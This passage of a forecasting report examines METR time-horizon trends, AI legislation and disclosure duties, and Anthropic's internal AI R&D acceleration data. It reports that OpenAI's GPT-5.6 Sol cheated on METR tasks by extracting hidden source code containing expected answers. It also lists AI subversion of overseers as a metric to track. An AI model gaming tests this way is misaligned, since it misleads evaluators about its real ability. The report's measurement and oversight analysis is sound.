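The starting value is at least as uncertain as the doubling time. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. With the 131-day doubling time, the trend would reach a working month in July 2026 if it started at 66 hours and in November 2027 if it started at 5 hours. Combining the extremes of both inputs widens the range to June 2026 through October 2028.

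The two inputs also come from different versions of METR's method. The three doubling times date from before 3 March 2026, when METR corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements, and the 12-hour figure dates from after the correction. METR publishes its data and code, so forecasters can refit the trend to corrected values.

Extrapolating from the slow trend can produce forecasts that are too low. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* describes a forecast made at the start of 2026. The long-run doubling time implied a horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year. The forecaster raised this to 24 hours to allow for faster recent progress, with a 20% chance of a result below about 15. Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours, half the year-end forecast, with more than ten months left.

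Newer measurements have not settled which speed is right. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. By that date the slow trend implied about 17 hours and the fast one about 25, so a lower bound of 16 fits both. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November and added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A new forecast should take both its starting value and its doubling time from the November tasks. Adding the November results to the January series would repeat the mismatch above, and could make the effect of new tasks look like a change in AI.

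### Too few long tasks

METR can locate a model's 50% point only if the model fails some tasks and solves others. By spring 2026, few tasks remained that the best models failed. Only five of the 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Of the 31 tasks of at least eight hours, METR had timed people on only five and estimated the length of the others. The 167-hour forecast was about ten times the 16-hour limit, so this set of tasks could not confirm or refute it.

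Longer tasks are expensive to make. Having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours, or $480,000 at $150 an hour, before counting failed attempts or the cost of writing the tasks.

When so few tasks decide the result, how a handful of runs are treated can change it greatly. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways. The last column applies the 131-day doubling time from late June.

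| Treatment of cheating | Horizon | 95% confidence interval | Horizon reaches 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | November 2027 |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | December 2026 |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Already passed |

METR usually counts runs in which a model exploits a weakness in the test as failures, but this may understate the ability of a model that could have solved the task honestly. Counting them as successes rewards the model for the exploit. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that mattered most. METR considered none of the three resulting figures robust. It judged from other scores supplied by OpenAI that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI also had the right to review METR's post before publication, although METR says it did not change its conclusions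 as a result.

The ceiling affects which results METR publishes. It publishes a horizon only when it considers the estimate reliable, and horizons are hardest to estimate for the strongest models. In early September 2026, its page still had no figures for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. A gap in the chart is therefore not evidence that progress has stopped.

### From scores to work

Benchmarks are arguably the earliest public signal of capability, because the filings and power records that come earlier cover only inputs. Forecasters who expected the trends to weaken have also done badly, both on the LiveCodeBench Pro problems and on METR's time horizon. Failures are informative too, because a model that can't complete a self-contained task with clear instructions is unlikely to manage the same task when the instructions are vague and only a colleague knows the necessary facts.

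Success on METR's tasks is limited evidence that AI can do paid work. METR says that its tasks are much "cleaner" than most paid work, and that performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of letting software check it. METR also timed people who were new to each task. Someone who knows the project would often finish sooner, so METR thinks its task lengths are probably too high. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the timings come from a sample of people too small and too biased to support the conclusions others draw. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that the tasks cover only software.

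Most of these objections lower the level of the trend more than its slope. METR finds that the horizon grows at a very similar rate at 50% and 80% success. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports similar exponential trends, at very different levels, in areas such as self-driving and computer use. A constant gap only delays the forecast. If an experienced insider works ten times as fast as METR's contractors, the horizon needs another 3.3 doublings to reach a month of the insider's time. At 131 days per doubling, that moves the forecast from June 2027 to August 2028. If the gap grew as fast as the horizon, the forecast would fail, because the length of real work that AI can do would stay the same.

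In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that the gap is growing. He uses figures that OpenAI and Google published on the tasks their staff give to AI. The tasks at which AI succeeded 80% of the time were about 16 minutes long at OpenAI, after he adjusted for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and about nine minutes long at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart and the ECI were 33 and 41 times as high. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than those estimates implied.

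The size of the gap is hard to dismiss, even allowing a factor of ten for expert speed. The evidence that it is widening is weaker, because it covers about four months at one company, and staff may hand over harder work as the models improve, which would hold down the success rate. Outsiders can't check either explanation without seeing the tasks.

An experiment with a public project supports the same conclusion about models' level of ability, but gives more support to using benchmarks to rank them. Volunteers in the NanoGPT speedrun compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each per run to improve on a speedrun record from March 2026. METR then estimated each model's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which AI and human researchers get the same improvement for their money.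 The AI is better value only below that budget.

The older GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 sped up training by about 1% and 1.5%. The highest expenditure horizon was about $3,300, little more than the roughly $2,500 that METR thinks people spend on a 1% gain. Newer models did better, as their scores would predict, but GPT-5's time horizon of several hours would not have predicted that it would achieve nothing here. The project is a single, highly optimised program, and the easy gains had probably already been made. METR also calls its estimate of human costs very uncertain.

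METR's November tests suggest that judgement is part of what the older benchmarks missed. Models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Staff opinions are harder to reproduce than automatic scores, so there is a trade-off between a test that outsiders can repeat and one that resembles skilled work.

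The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has tried to avoid depending on particular tests. *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* notes that even AI researchers find it unclear how benchmark results relate to real tasks. The OECD's experts rated AI on nine human abilities, such as language and social interaction, on five-level scales. These ratings cover far more of what people do at work than individual benchmarks do. But the published ratings date from November 2024, more than a year before Claude Opus 4.6 was released, so they are too old to track the frontier.

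Records of software production can help show whether benchmark gains carry over to real work. Research by He and colleagues put pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code, at 2.09 times their baseline. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose findings MIT Sloan published in September 2026, estimated that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%. At the upper estimate, each release took more than twice as much coding activity as before (2.8 ÷ 1.3).

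This may be because reviewing and testing have not sped up as much as writing code, or because programmers split their work into smaller changes or start projects they never finish. Pull requests and other counts of activity can't distinguish between these explanations. Counts of releases are limited too, since one release may contain a single correction and another a year's work. Downloads would be a closer measure of value, and in the second study they did not rise to match.

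Neither result contradicts the benchmarks, because writing code is only one step in delivering software. But the 30% is a better starting point than the 180% for forecasting software output, and both are better than a horizon that doubles every few months. A benchmark trend is more useful for predicting which well-defined tasks AI will soon be able to do. Forecasters can later check releases and downloads to see whether anyone benefits.

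## Enacted statutes

A statute can give a forecaster evidence of what legislators believed and feared about AI, what developers or users may no longer do, and what companies must now disclose. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, records legislators' beliefs and requires disclosures but restricts developers very little.

In the opening findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature wrote that advances in AI capability could pose catastrophic risk, citing a report commissioned by the governor and testimony from hearings. Legislators ran no tests of their own. A forecaster who has read the research behind that report learns almost nothing new about capability from the finding, and would count the same evidence twice by treating it as additional evidence.

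A restriction can affect future capability if it limits training or the supply of compute. Most AI laws restrict particular uses instead. The European Union's "high-risk" rules, for example, cover AI in areas such as hiring, education and credit. They could slow adoption in Europe without changing what the next model can do.

Disclosure duties are the legal requirements most directly relevant to AI capability, because they can produce records that outsiders would otherwise never see, such as the results of a company's tests for dangerous abilities. Even then, the evidence comes from the reports that companies file, not from the law's existence.

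One objection to using laws as evidence of AI progress is that they follow politics and incidents more closely than technology. For example, California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, a less strict bill on the same kind of model, which a California State Assembly committee analysis describes as much narrower. Models had not become less capable in between. The EU banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent after "nudification" apps had spread, so the ban confirms a capability that the apps' users had already demonstrated.

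The objection is largely right about beliefs. Suppose a forecaster thinks a state has a 60% chance of passing a law on advanced AI if progress will be fast, and a 50% chance if it will be slow. The law's passage then has a likelihood ratio of 1.2, so it would raise a 30% forecast of fast progress to only 34%. But the objection is much weaker for disclosure, because a company's safety report is equally informative whatever legislators' reasons for requiring it. Politics matters to disclosure mainly because it decides whether the requirement lasts long enough to produce any reports.

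### Coding a law one duty at a time

A forecaster should track each duty separately, because a single law's duties can begin years apart. For each duty, she should note the date of every stage below and the date she checked it.

| Stage | What to note | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced | Date and sponsors | Some legislators' interest |
| Passed | Date in each chamber | Majority support at that time |
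| Signed | Date and any conditions | The text is nearly settled, but not always |
| In force | Date the law takes legal effect | Companies have a reason to prepare |
| Duties applicable | First date a company can break the rule, and who is exempt | Conduct may change, and reports may appear |
| Enforced | Investigations, fines and court orders | Breaking the rule has a cost |
| Amended or repealed | New text or dates, kept beside the old ones | Earlier forecasts may need correcting |

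A bill's introduction is weak evidence that it will become law. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*, a yearly collection of AI statistics, counted 221 AI bills in the US Congress in 2024, and four of them passed.

A statute can change substantially even after it is signed. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act, a law on advanced AI models, in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the version she signed in March 2026 substantially overhauled the original. Anyone who had coded the December text in detail then had to code the new version.

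The next table gives the full coding for the EU AI Act's set of duties for high-risk uses and for the duty under Colorado's 2024 AI Act to assess the impact of high-risk systems.

| Stage | EU duties for high-risk uses | Colorado's impact assessments |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced | April 2021 | April 2024 |
| Passed | Parliament in March 2024, Council in May | May 2024 |
| Signed | June 2024 | May 2024 |
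| In force | 1 August 2024 | Never |
| Duties applicable | Planned for 2 August 2026, now 2 December 2027 | Planned for February 2026, then June 2026; never applied |
| Enforced | No, because the duties do not apply yet | Never |
| Amended or repealed | Amended in July 2026 | Delayed in 2025, repealed in May 2026 |

The EU changed its dates through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus. The European Commission proposed it in November 2025, and the Council gave final approval on 29 June 2026. Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* (2026) dates its publication to 24 July, nine days before the high-risk duties were due to begin. The Omnibus delayed the duties for high-risk uses by 16 months and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to August 2028.

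The European Union explained in the regulation that it delayed the rules because technical standards and guidance were late and member states had been slow to set up supervisory authorities. The delay is therefore evidence about the readiness of regulators, not about the pace of AI.

Someone who assumes that an enacted law already applies will misread later evidence about its effects. Suppose a forecaster saw in 2024 that the AI Act was in force and predicted that its high-risk duties would slow the use of AI in European hiring from August 2026. In November 2026 she sees no slowdown and concludes that regulation has little effect on adoption. But the duties did not yet apply, so she has not tested her prediction. The absence of a slowdown was just as likely whether or not the duties would eventually affect adoption, so its likelihood ratio is about 1.

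A system already on the EU market by December 2027 is generally exempt from the duties until its design changes significantly, and the company can keep selling new units of the same model. Companies therefore have a reason to launch products before the deadline. A forecaster could mistake a rush of launches in late 2027 for faster technical progress.

National Law Review (2026) warns against treating the whole AI Act as paused. The Act's first bans have applied since February 2025, and its duties for general-purpose models since August 2025. The Omnibus also added a ban on non-consensual sexual images, which applies from 2 December 2026.

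Colorado shows why the right unit is the duty rather than the law. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) reports that Governor Jared Polis signed the 2024 act with reservations, and that legislators who could not agree on changes in 2025 only postponed it. In April 2026 xAI sued to block the act, and the US Department of Justice joined the case on xAI's side. McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor's enforcement blocked* (2026) reports that a federal magistrate judge then blocked enforcement. The judge did not rule that the act was unconstitutional. The state's attorney general and xAI had jointly asked for the pause, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

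Polis signed a replacement, SB 189, on 14 May. Morrison Foerster (2026) concluded that the 2024 act would never take effect, while *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, described a partial repeal and a further delay. Both descriptions are reasonable, and coding each duty separately removes the conflict. Legislators repealed the impact assessment requirement, kept narrower duties to notify people about automated decisions and let them ask for human review, and moved the start date to 1 January 2027. As Davis Wright Tremaine noted in May, xAI's lawsuit could still delay that date.

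Companies can respond to an enacted law before any duty applies, by hiring lawyers and redesigning products. A forecaster of compliance spending should therefore give some weight to a law that is in force but does not yet apply, though anyone who needs data from the law should wait for the application date.

### Why a count of AI laws measures little

By Stanford HAI's count, US states passed one AI law in 2016, 49 in 2023 and 131 in 2024. The next edition of its report, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), gives 150 for 2025. These counts are a poor measure of how quickly AI is advancing or how tightly states regulate it.

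The search counts a state law if its final text contains the phrase "artificial intelligence", so a law can count because of one minor provision. The 2025 edition's examples include a Massachusetts act that spends $1.26 billion on information technology, of which $25 million is for AI in state government. A law that regulates the same software under another name may not count. Colorado's SB 189 regulates "automated decision-making technology", and the search could miss a similarly worded law that never used the phrase "artificial intelligence".

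Bundling provisions into one act lowers the count of laws. The annual US defence authorisation act can contain many AI provisions that began as separate bills, but it counts as one law. If Congress passed the same provisions separately, the total would rise without any change in policy.

The count also includes laws that limit regulation, and each adds one to the total, just as a restriction would. Montana's Right to Compute Act, for example, limits the government's power to restrict computing. Colorado's 2024 act was counted too, although no company ever had to obey it. The 2025 edition described the act's duties in the present tense, which could lead readers to think they already applied.

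Legislative calendars also affect the series. Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota normally hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years. Subtracting the state totals in one edition from those in the next gives these four states 31 AI laws in 2025. If they passed none in 2024, the count for the other 46 states fell from 131 to about 119. The national rise from 131 to 150 could therefore come entirely from these four legislatures being in session. The fall in the other states would not match benchmark trends, none of which suggests that AI progress reversed in 2025.

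International counts are less stable. The 2025 edition counted 27 national AI laws in the United States from 2016 to 2024, while the 2026 edition counted 25 from 2016 to 2025. Russia's total fell from 20 to five. These totals fell because Stanford HAI changed its method and began using data from Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology policy, not because the countries repealed laws. The tracker's classifications also involve judgement. Its entry for the Omnibus, *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* (2026), classes the law as cybersecurity regulation by the executive branch, so someone who filtered for acts of a legislature could miss it.

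Stanford HAI cautions that the number of laws doesn't measure their significance, because one major law can outweigh dozens of narrow ones. A more useful total would include only duties that apply on a given date, grouped by whom they bind and the penalty for a violation. Colorado's 2024 act would not have added to that total in any year.

### Executive orders and the White House accord

An executive order can create duties quickly, but the next president can quickly end them. President Biden's 2023 order on AI included reporting requirements for developers of advanced models. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, which cut off the data that a forecaster might have expected from it. Repealing a statute takes another vote, which offers some protection, although Colorado's legislators repealed most of a law before it applied.

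Executive orders can also weaken statutes that they cannot repeal. In December 2025 Trump told the Department of Justice to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and tied some federal funding to states' willingness to avoid such laws. A forecaster should therefore lower the probability that a state duty will start on time, but still code the law as enacted.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has even less legal force, because companies can withdraw from their commitments without breaking any law. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that Trump and the heads of leading AI companies had signed it. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety.

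Calling the accord "signed" is misleading because no legislature passed it. It belongs in a separate list of commitments, with no legislative stage recorded. It could still produce evidence if the outside auditors publish their findings, and a company that makes a false public statement about an audit might face a claim of deceiving investors or customers. Until such evidence appears, the accord shows mainly that six companies thought it worthwhile to sign.

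### Compute thresholds as dated guesses

Several legislatures that want to regulate only the most capable models identify them by the compute used in training. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk". California and New York set the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ FLOP.

These compute thresholds reflect what policymakers thought in 2023 about which models would matter. Biden's order used 10²⁶ in October 2023, and California adopted the same figure in 2025. EU negotiators settled on 10²⁵ in December 2023, when GPT-4 was probably one of very few models above it.

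Hardware has since made both thresholds much easier to cross. A training run that achieved 30% of the Abilene campus's rated 1.7 × 10²⁶ operations a day would pass 10²⁵ in under five hours and 10²⁶ in about two days. Growth in the number of models above these thresholds is therefore mainly evidence that compute has become more plentiful.

Better training methods cause the opposite problem. Suppose the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. A model that needed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2023 would need only 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 2026, below even the EU's threshold. Regulators would miss a model as capable as one they had meant to cover. The California Legislature foresaw something like this and wrote in SB 53 that smaller developers' models might one day need further legislation.

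The laws allow for some correction. The European Commission can change the EU threshold or designate a model below it as posing systemic risk, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model poses no such risk. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the state's definitions.

Both states also use financial thresholds to decide who has the heaviest duties. New York's original act covered models whose training compute cost more than $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The final version follows California in singling out "large" developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. A well-funded laboratory with no products could therefore train a leading model and still avoid the strictest duties. Forecasters would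 do better to treat a crossed threshold as evidence of a developer's reporting duties than of its model's capabilities.

### What developers must report

SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, which the law defines roughly as risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. When they release a new model, they must also publish a transparency report that summarises their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They may redact trade secrets and security details.

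Other information goes only to the state. According to the floor analysis in the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), reports on critical safety incidents go to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency. Large developers must also send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally. These summaries could be especially valuable to a forecaster, but the public can't request them.

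| Law | What developers must provide | Recipient | Public? | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Safety frameworks and transparency reports | Anyone | Yes, with redactions | Duty has applied since January |
| California SB 53 | Incident reports and summaries of internal risks | Office of Emergency Services | No, but the office must publish anonymised incident totals | First totals not due until 2027 |
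| New York RAISE Act | Safety frameworks | Anyone | Yes | Duty begins on 1 January 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | Incident reports | Department of Financial Services | Not directly | Duty begins on 1 January 2027 |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Summary of training data | Anyone | Yes | Applies to new models; those released before August 2025 have until August 2027 |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Technical documents, notice of crossing 10²⁵ FLOP, serious incidents | EU AI Office | Mostly not | Applies, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026 |

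Much of what the public could read by December 2026 was therefore written by companies about themselves. Anthropic, for instance, published its California framework in December 2025, just before the duty began. Frameworks describe procedures, so a forecaster of capability will learn more from the test results in a transparency report. Illinois's SB 315 also concerns developers of advanced models. Before expecting data from it, a forecaster should check when each duty applies, who receives the reports and whether the recipients can publish them.

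Incident reports will be hard to compare across states. Pozza, Scott and White point out in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that New York requires developers to disclose incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. A report written within three days will often be less complete. Davis Polk adds that New York's regulator can accept compliance with federal rules or guidance as an alternative way to report incidents. If reported incidents rise in 2027, the forecaster should first check how much of the rise comes from New York's reporting requirement taking effect.

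California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of the revenue of any company large enough to qualify. A false statement in a securities filing can cost far more. EU fines can reach 3% of worldwide revenue, which gives companies a stronger incentive to be accurate, but most of the documents the EU rules produce stay with the regulator.

Audits would help, but SB 53 requires developers only to disclose how they used outside evaluators. The vetoed SB 1047 would have required an annual outside audit. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) calls SB 53 a limited regime and questions whether disclosure is an adequate answer to catastrophic risk. A forecaster can use the disclosures even if that criticism is right, but she should trust them less than audited figures and remember that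 the company chose most of the tests.

California also requires developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data. According to CalMatters, this requirement began at the start of 2026. A general description of the data is unlikely to reveal benchmark contamination, which occurs when the answers to a test are in the training data.

### Reporting job losses

Governments have begun to apply the same approach to employment. In March 2025, New York's Department of Labor began asking employers, in the notices they file before mass layoffs, whether automation, including AI, was a cause. This was a change to a form under an existing statute, so a count of new laws would not include it. By early 2026, about 160 companies had filed notices and none had answered yes.

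Either AI was causing few layoffs, or companies did not want to blame it, or managers could not separate it from other causes. Suppose the chance that no company would answer yes was 90% if AI layoffs were rare and 60% if they were common. The likelihood ratio for common layoffs would be 0.67, which would lower a 30% probability that they were common to about 22%. The form would also miss firms that stopped hiring without laying anyone off, which is the pattern in the ADP data.

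The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, a federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced in November 2025, would cover some of those cases by requiring large companies to report the layoffs, hires and unfilled positions they attribute to AI. The figures would still depend on what companies were willing to attribute to AI, but a forecaster could compare them with payroll records for the same occupations.

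## Data that only the laboratories hold

The new AI laws have made few of the laboratories' internal records public. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the early transparency laws do not focus on how far AI has taken over the work of building AI. Most evidence on that subject still comes from voluntary releases, so a forecaster who accepts only public records misses most of it.

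The loss matters because faster AI research would bring forward the dates in most other capability forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by the research organisation RAND, calls AI's effect on the speed of AI research the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains. It recommends that laboratories track this themselves, because outsiders' inferences from indirect signs would be far less reliable. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* similarly says that public benchmarks measure what models can do but not how much they speed up AI development.

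### What outsiders cannot see

Most AI experiments never lead to a product. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went on final training runs, and the other 90% on experiments and other training that did not directly shape a released model. Outsiders see the released models but almost none of the failed experiments. A record of those failures could show whether good ideas are getting harder to find, and whether AI agents choose better experiments than people or just run more of them.

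Cunningham and colleagues also found no public data on how much laboratories spend on running AI models to do research. OpenAI came closest in July 2026, when it reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. It did not give the starting share, so the rise could have been from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics to fill such gaps. It recommends using several together because none tracks automation perfectly. The table lists five of the metrics, with the paper's suggestions for getting the data from the companies.

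| Metric | What a forecaster could learn | Suggested route |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution of compute | Whether experiments or AI agents are taking a larger share | Outside estimates, or confidential reports to governments |
| Number of researchers | Whether progress continues when hiring slows | Outside estimates |
| Capital share of research spending | Whether companies are replacing staff with computing | Confidential reports, perhaps released as industry totals |
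| Researchers' use of time | Whether people have moved from writing code to checking it | Time-tracking tools built by third parties |
| AI subversion incidents | How often AI systems work against the people overseeing them | Confidential reports to governments |

Cunningham and colleagues' model shows how much the missing data matter. They ask when progress would become self-sustaining, meaning that AI would keep speeding up its own improvement without any growth in staff or computing power. In simplified form, their condition is:

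return to research × research gain per index point × index points per unit of efficiency > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency (how little compute a given capability needs) divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and effort both triple each year, which gives a return of 1. They estimate that the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency. For progress to be self-sustaining, each additional index point would therefore have to raise research productivity by at least 1 / 6.5, or about 15%. They estimate about 9% from engineers' reported gains. Multiplying the three figures gives 1 × 0.09 × 6.5, or 0.59, which is below the 1 required, so progress is not yet self-sustaining.

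That conclusion depends on numbers that laboratories could supply. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, in which efficiency improves tenfold a year instead of threefold. With the same growth in research effort, the return to research would be 2.1 and the product about 1.2, above the threshold. If laboratories' use of AI agents has made research effort grow faster than assumed, the product falls again. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask companies for the training compute of models since 2024 and for their spending on staff, experiments and AI agents.

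### What it means for Claude to "lead"

In September 2026 Anthropic published the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, the most detailed self-report so far. It uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (full autonomy). The levels that matter most are 3 and 4, which Raj explains in *AI is now building AI*. At level 3, AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of a task under close human direction. At level 4, it "leads", completing most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

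Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. A forecaster's conclusion can depend on which level they use. RAND's review suggests rethinking long timelines if AI systems substantially automate more than 50% of AI research. Anthropic had passed that threshold by August if "substantially" means level 3, but had reached only about half of it if the word means level 4.

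IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation.

Using Claude as the rater is a weakness, though Anthropic disclosed it. Written records may capture everything an agent did but omit a conversation in which a researcher chose the approach, and two Claude models could both overlook this. Independent people could cheaply check a random sample of 200 tasks, which would give a 95% margin of error of about six points around 26%, enough to detect a serious exaggeration.

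The index is also weak evidence of how much AI speeds up research. If all tasks took equal time, and AI did its 26% instantly while the rest took as long as before, research would be about 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74). The real gain could be larger, because AI also helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller, because people have to check what it produces.

Two readings are also too few to support a forecast. A straight line from 1% in February to 26% in August reaches 50% in February 2027, while a logistic curve through the same points reaches it in October 2026. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* calls the index a prototype, and Anthropic plans to publish such figures regularly, so later readings should help if the definition stays the same.

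Anthropic reports research speed separately, and by autumn 2026 it had not claimed a sustained doubling. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi gives the figures from two system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times in the card for Haiku 5.5.

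### Code and revenue

Shares of code written by AI are easier to quote than the index but harder to compare. Chan and colleagues cite Alphabet's figure that AI generates 50% of new code at Google. Anthropic's figure is over 80%, but it covers merged code, meaning code accepted into the company's shared codebase. Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 lines, and an engineer discards 600 of them, adds 100 of her own and merges the result. AI wrote 91% of all the code produced but 80% of the code merged. There may be a real gap between Google and Anthropic, but we can't tell its size from these two percentages.

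AI can write most of a laboratory's code without speeding up its research to the same degree. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. Engineers' impressions of how much AI speeds them up are also unreliable. In a controlled trial with early-2025 tools, METR found that experienced developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, but that does not make people better at judging their own speed.

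Revenue figures that laboratories announce or leak before they file accounts need similar care. Many are annualized, which means they are a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12. Cunningham and colleagues put revenue growth at AI companies at around threefold a year, with exceptions such as Anthropic. If growth is steady at that rate, annualized revenue is about 65% higher than revenue over the previous 12 months, even if both figures are accurate. Companies may also count sales through a cloud partner in full or only their own share. Once a laboratory files accounts, as Anthropic did in October 2026, the filed revenue should replace the announced figure. Revenue is better evidence of use than of research speed, since outside investors pay for much of the research.

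### What METR was allowed to see

METR's staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic from August to October 2026, at the company's invitation. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says the work was equivalent to about two and a half people working full-time. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The reviewers saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcount, staff surveys and spending on AI agents, and held about 15 interviews. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

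Anthropic could also redact anything non-public from the report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed a majority of the evidence its reviewers found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

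METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on Anthropic's version of the capability index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

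Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's other cautions. The index favours tasks that are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributed around 80% of the acceleration to AI, but with much less confidence.

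METR's estimate is far below some other internal measures. Cunningham and colleagues cite a roughly eightfold rise in lines of code merged per Anthropic engineer per day since 2024. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that staff using the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as without AI. METR considered the informal polls behind that number very weak evidence. If METR is right, a forecaster who accepted the figure of 12 would have overestimated the company's acceleration by a factor of six.

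As thezvi points out, someone looking only at released models could see one jump, at Claude Mythos, and no lasting change in the trend. The acceleration was clearer in data that included three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October. If Anthropic releases those models, outsiders can test them, so relying on public data may delay benchmark scores by only a few months. Data on failed experiments and the division of compute might never become public.

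METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version described research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic considered a figure above two plausible, but thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. It judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

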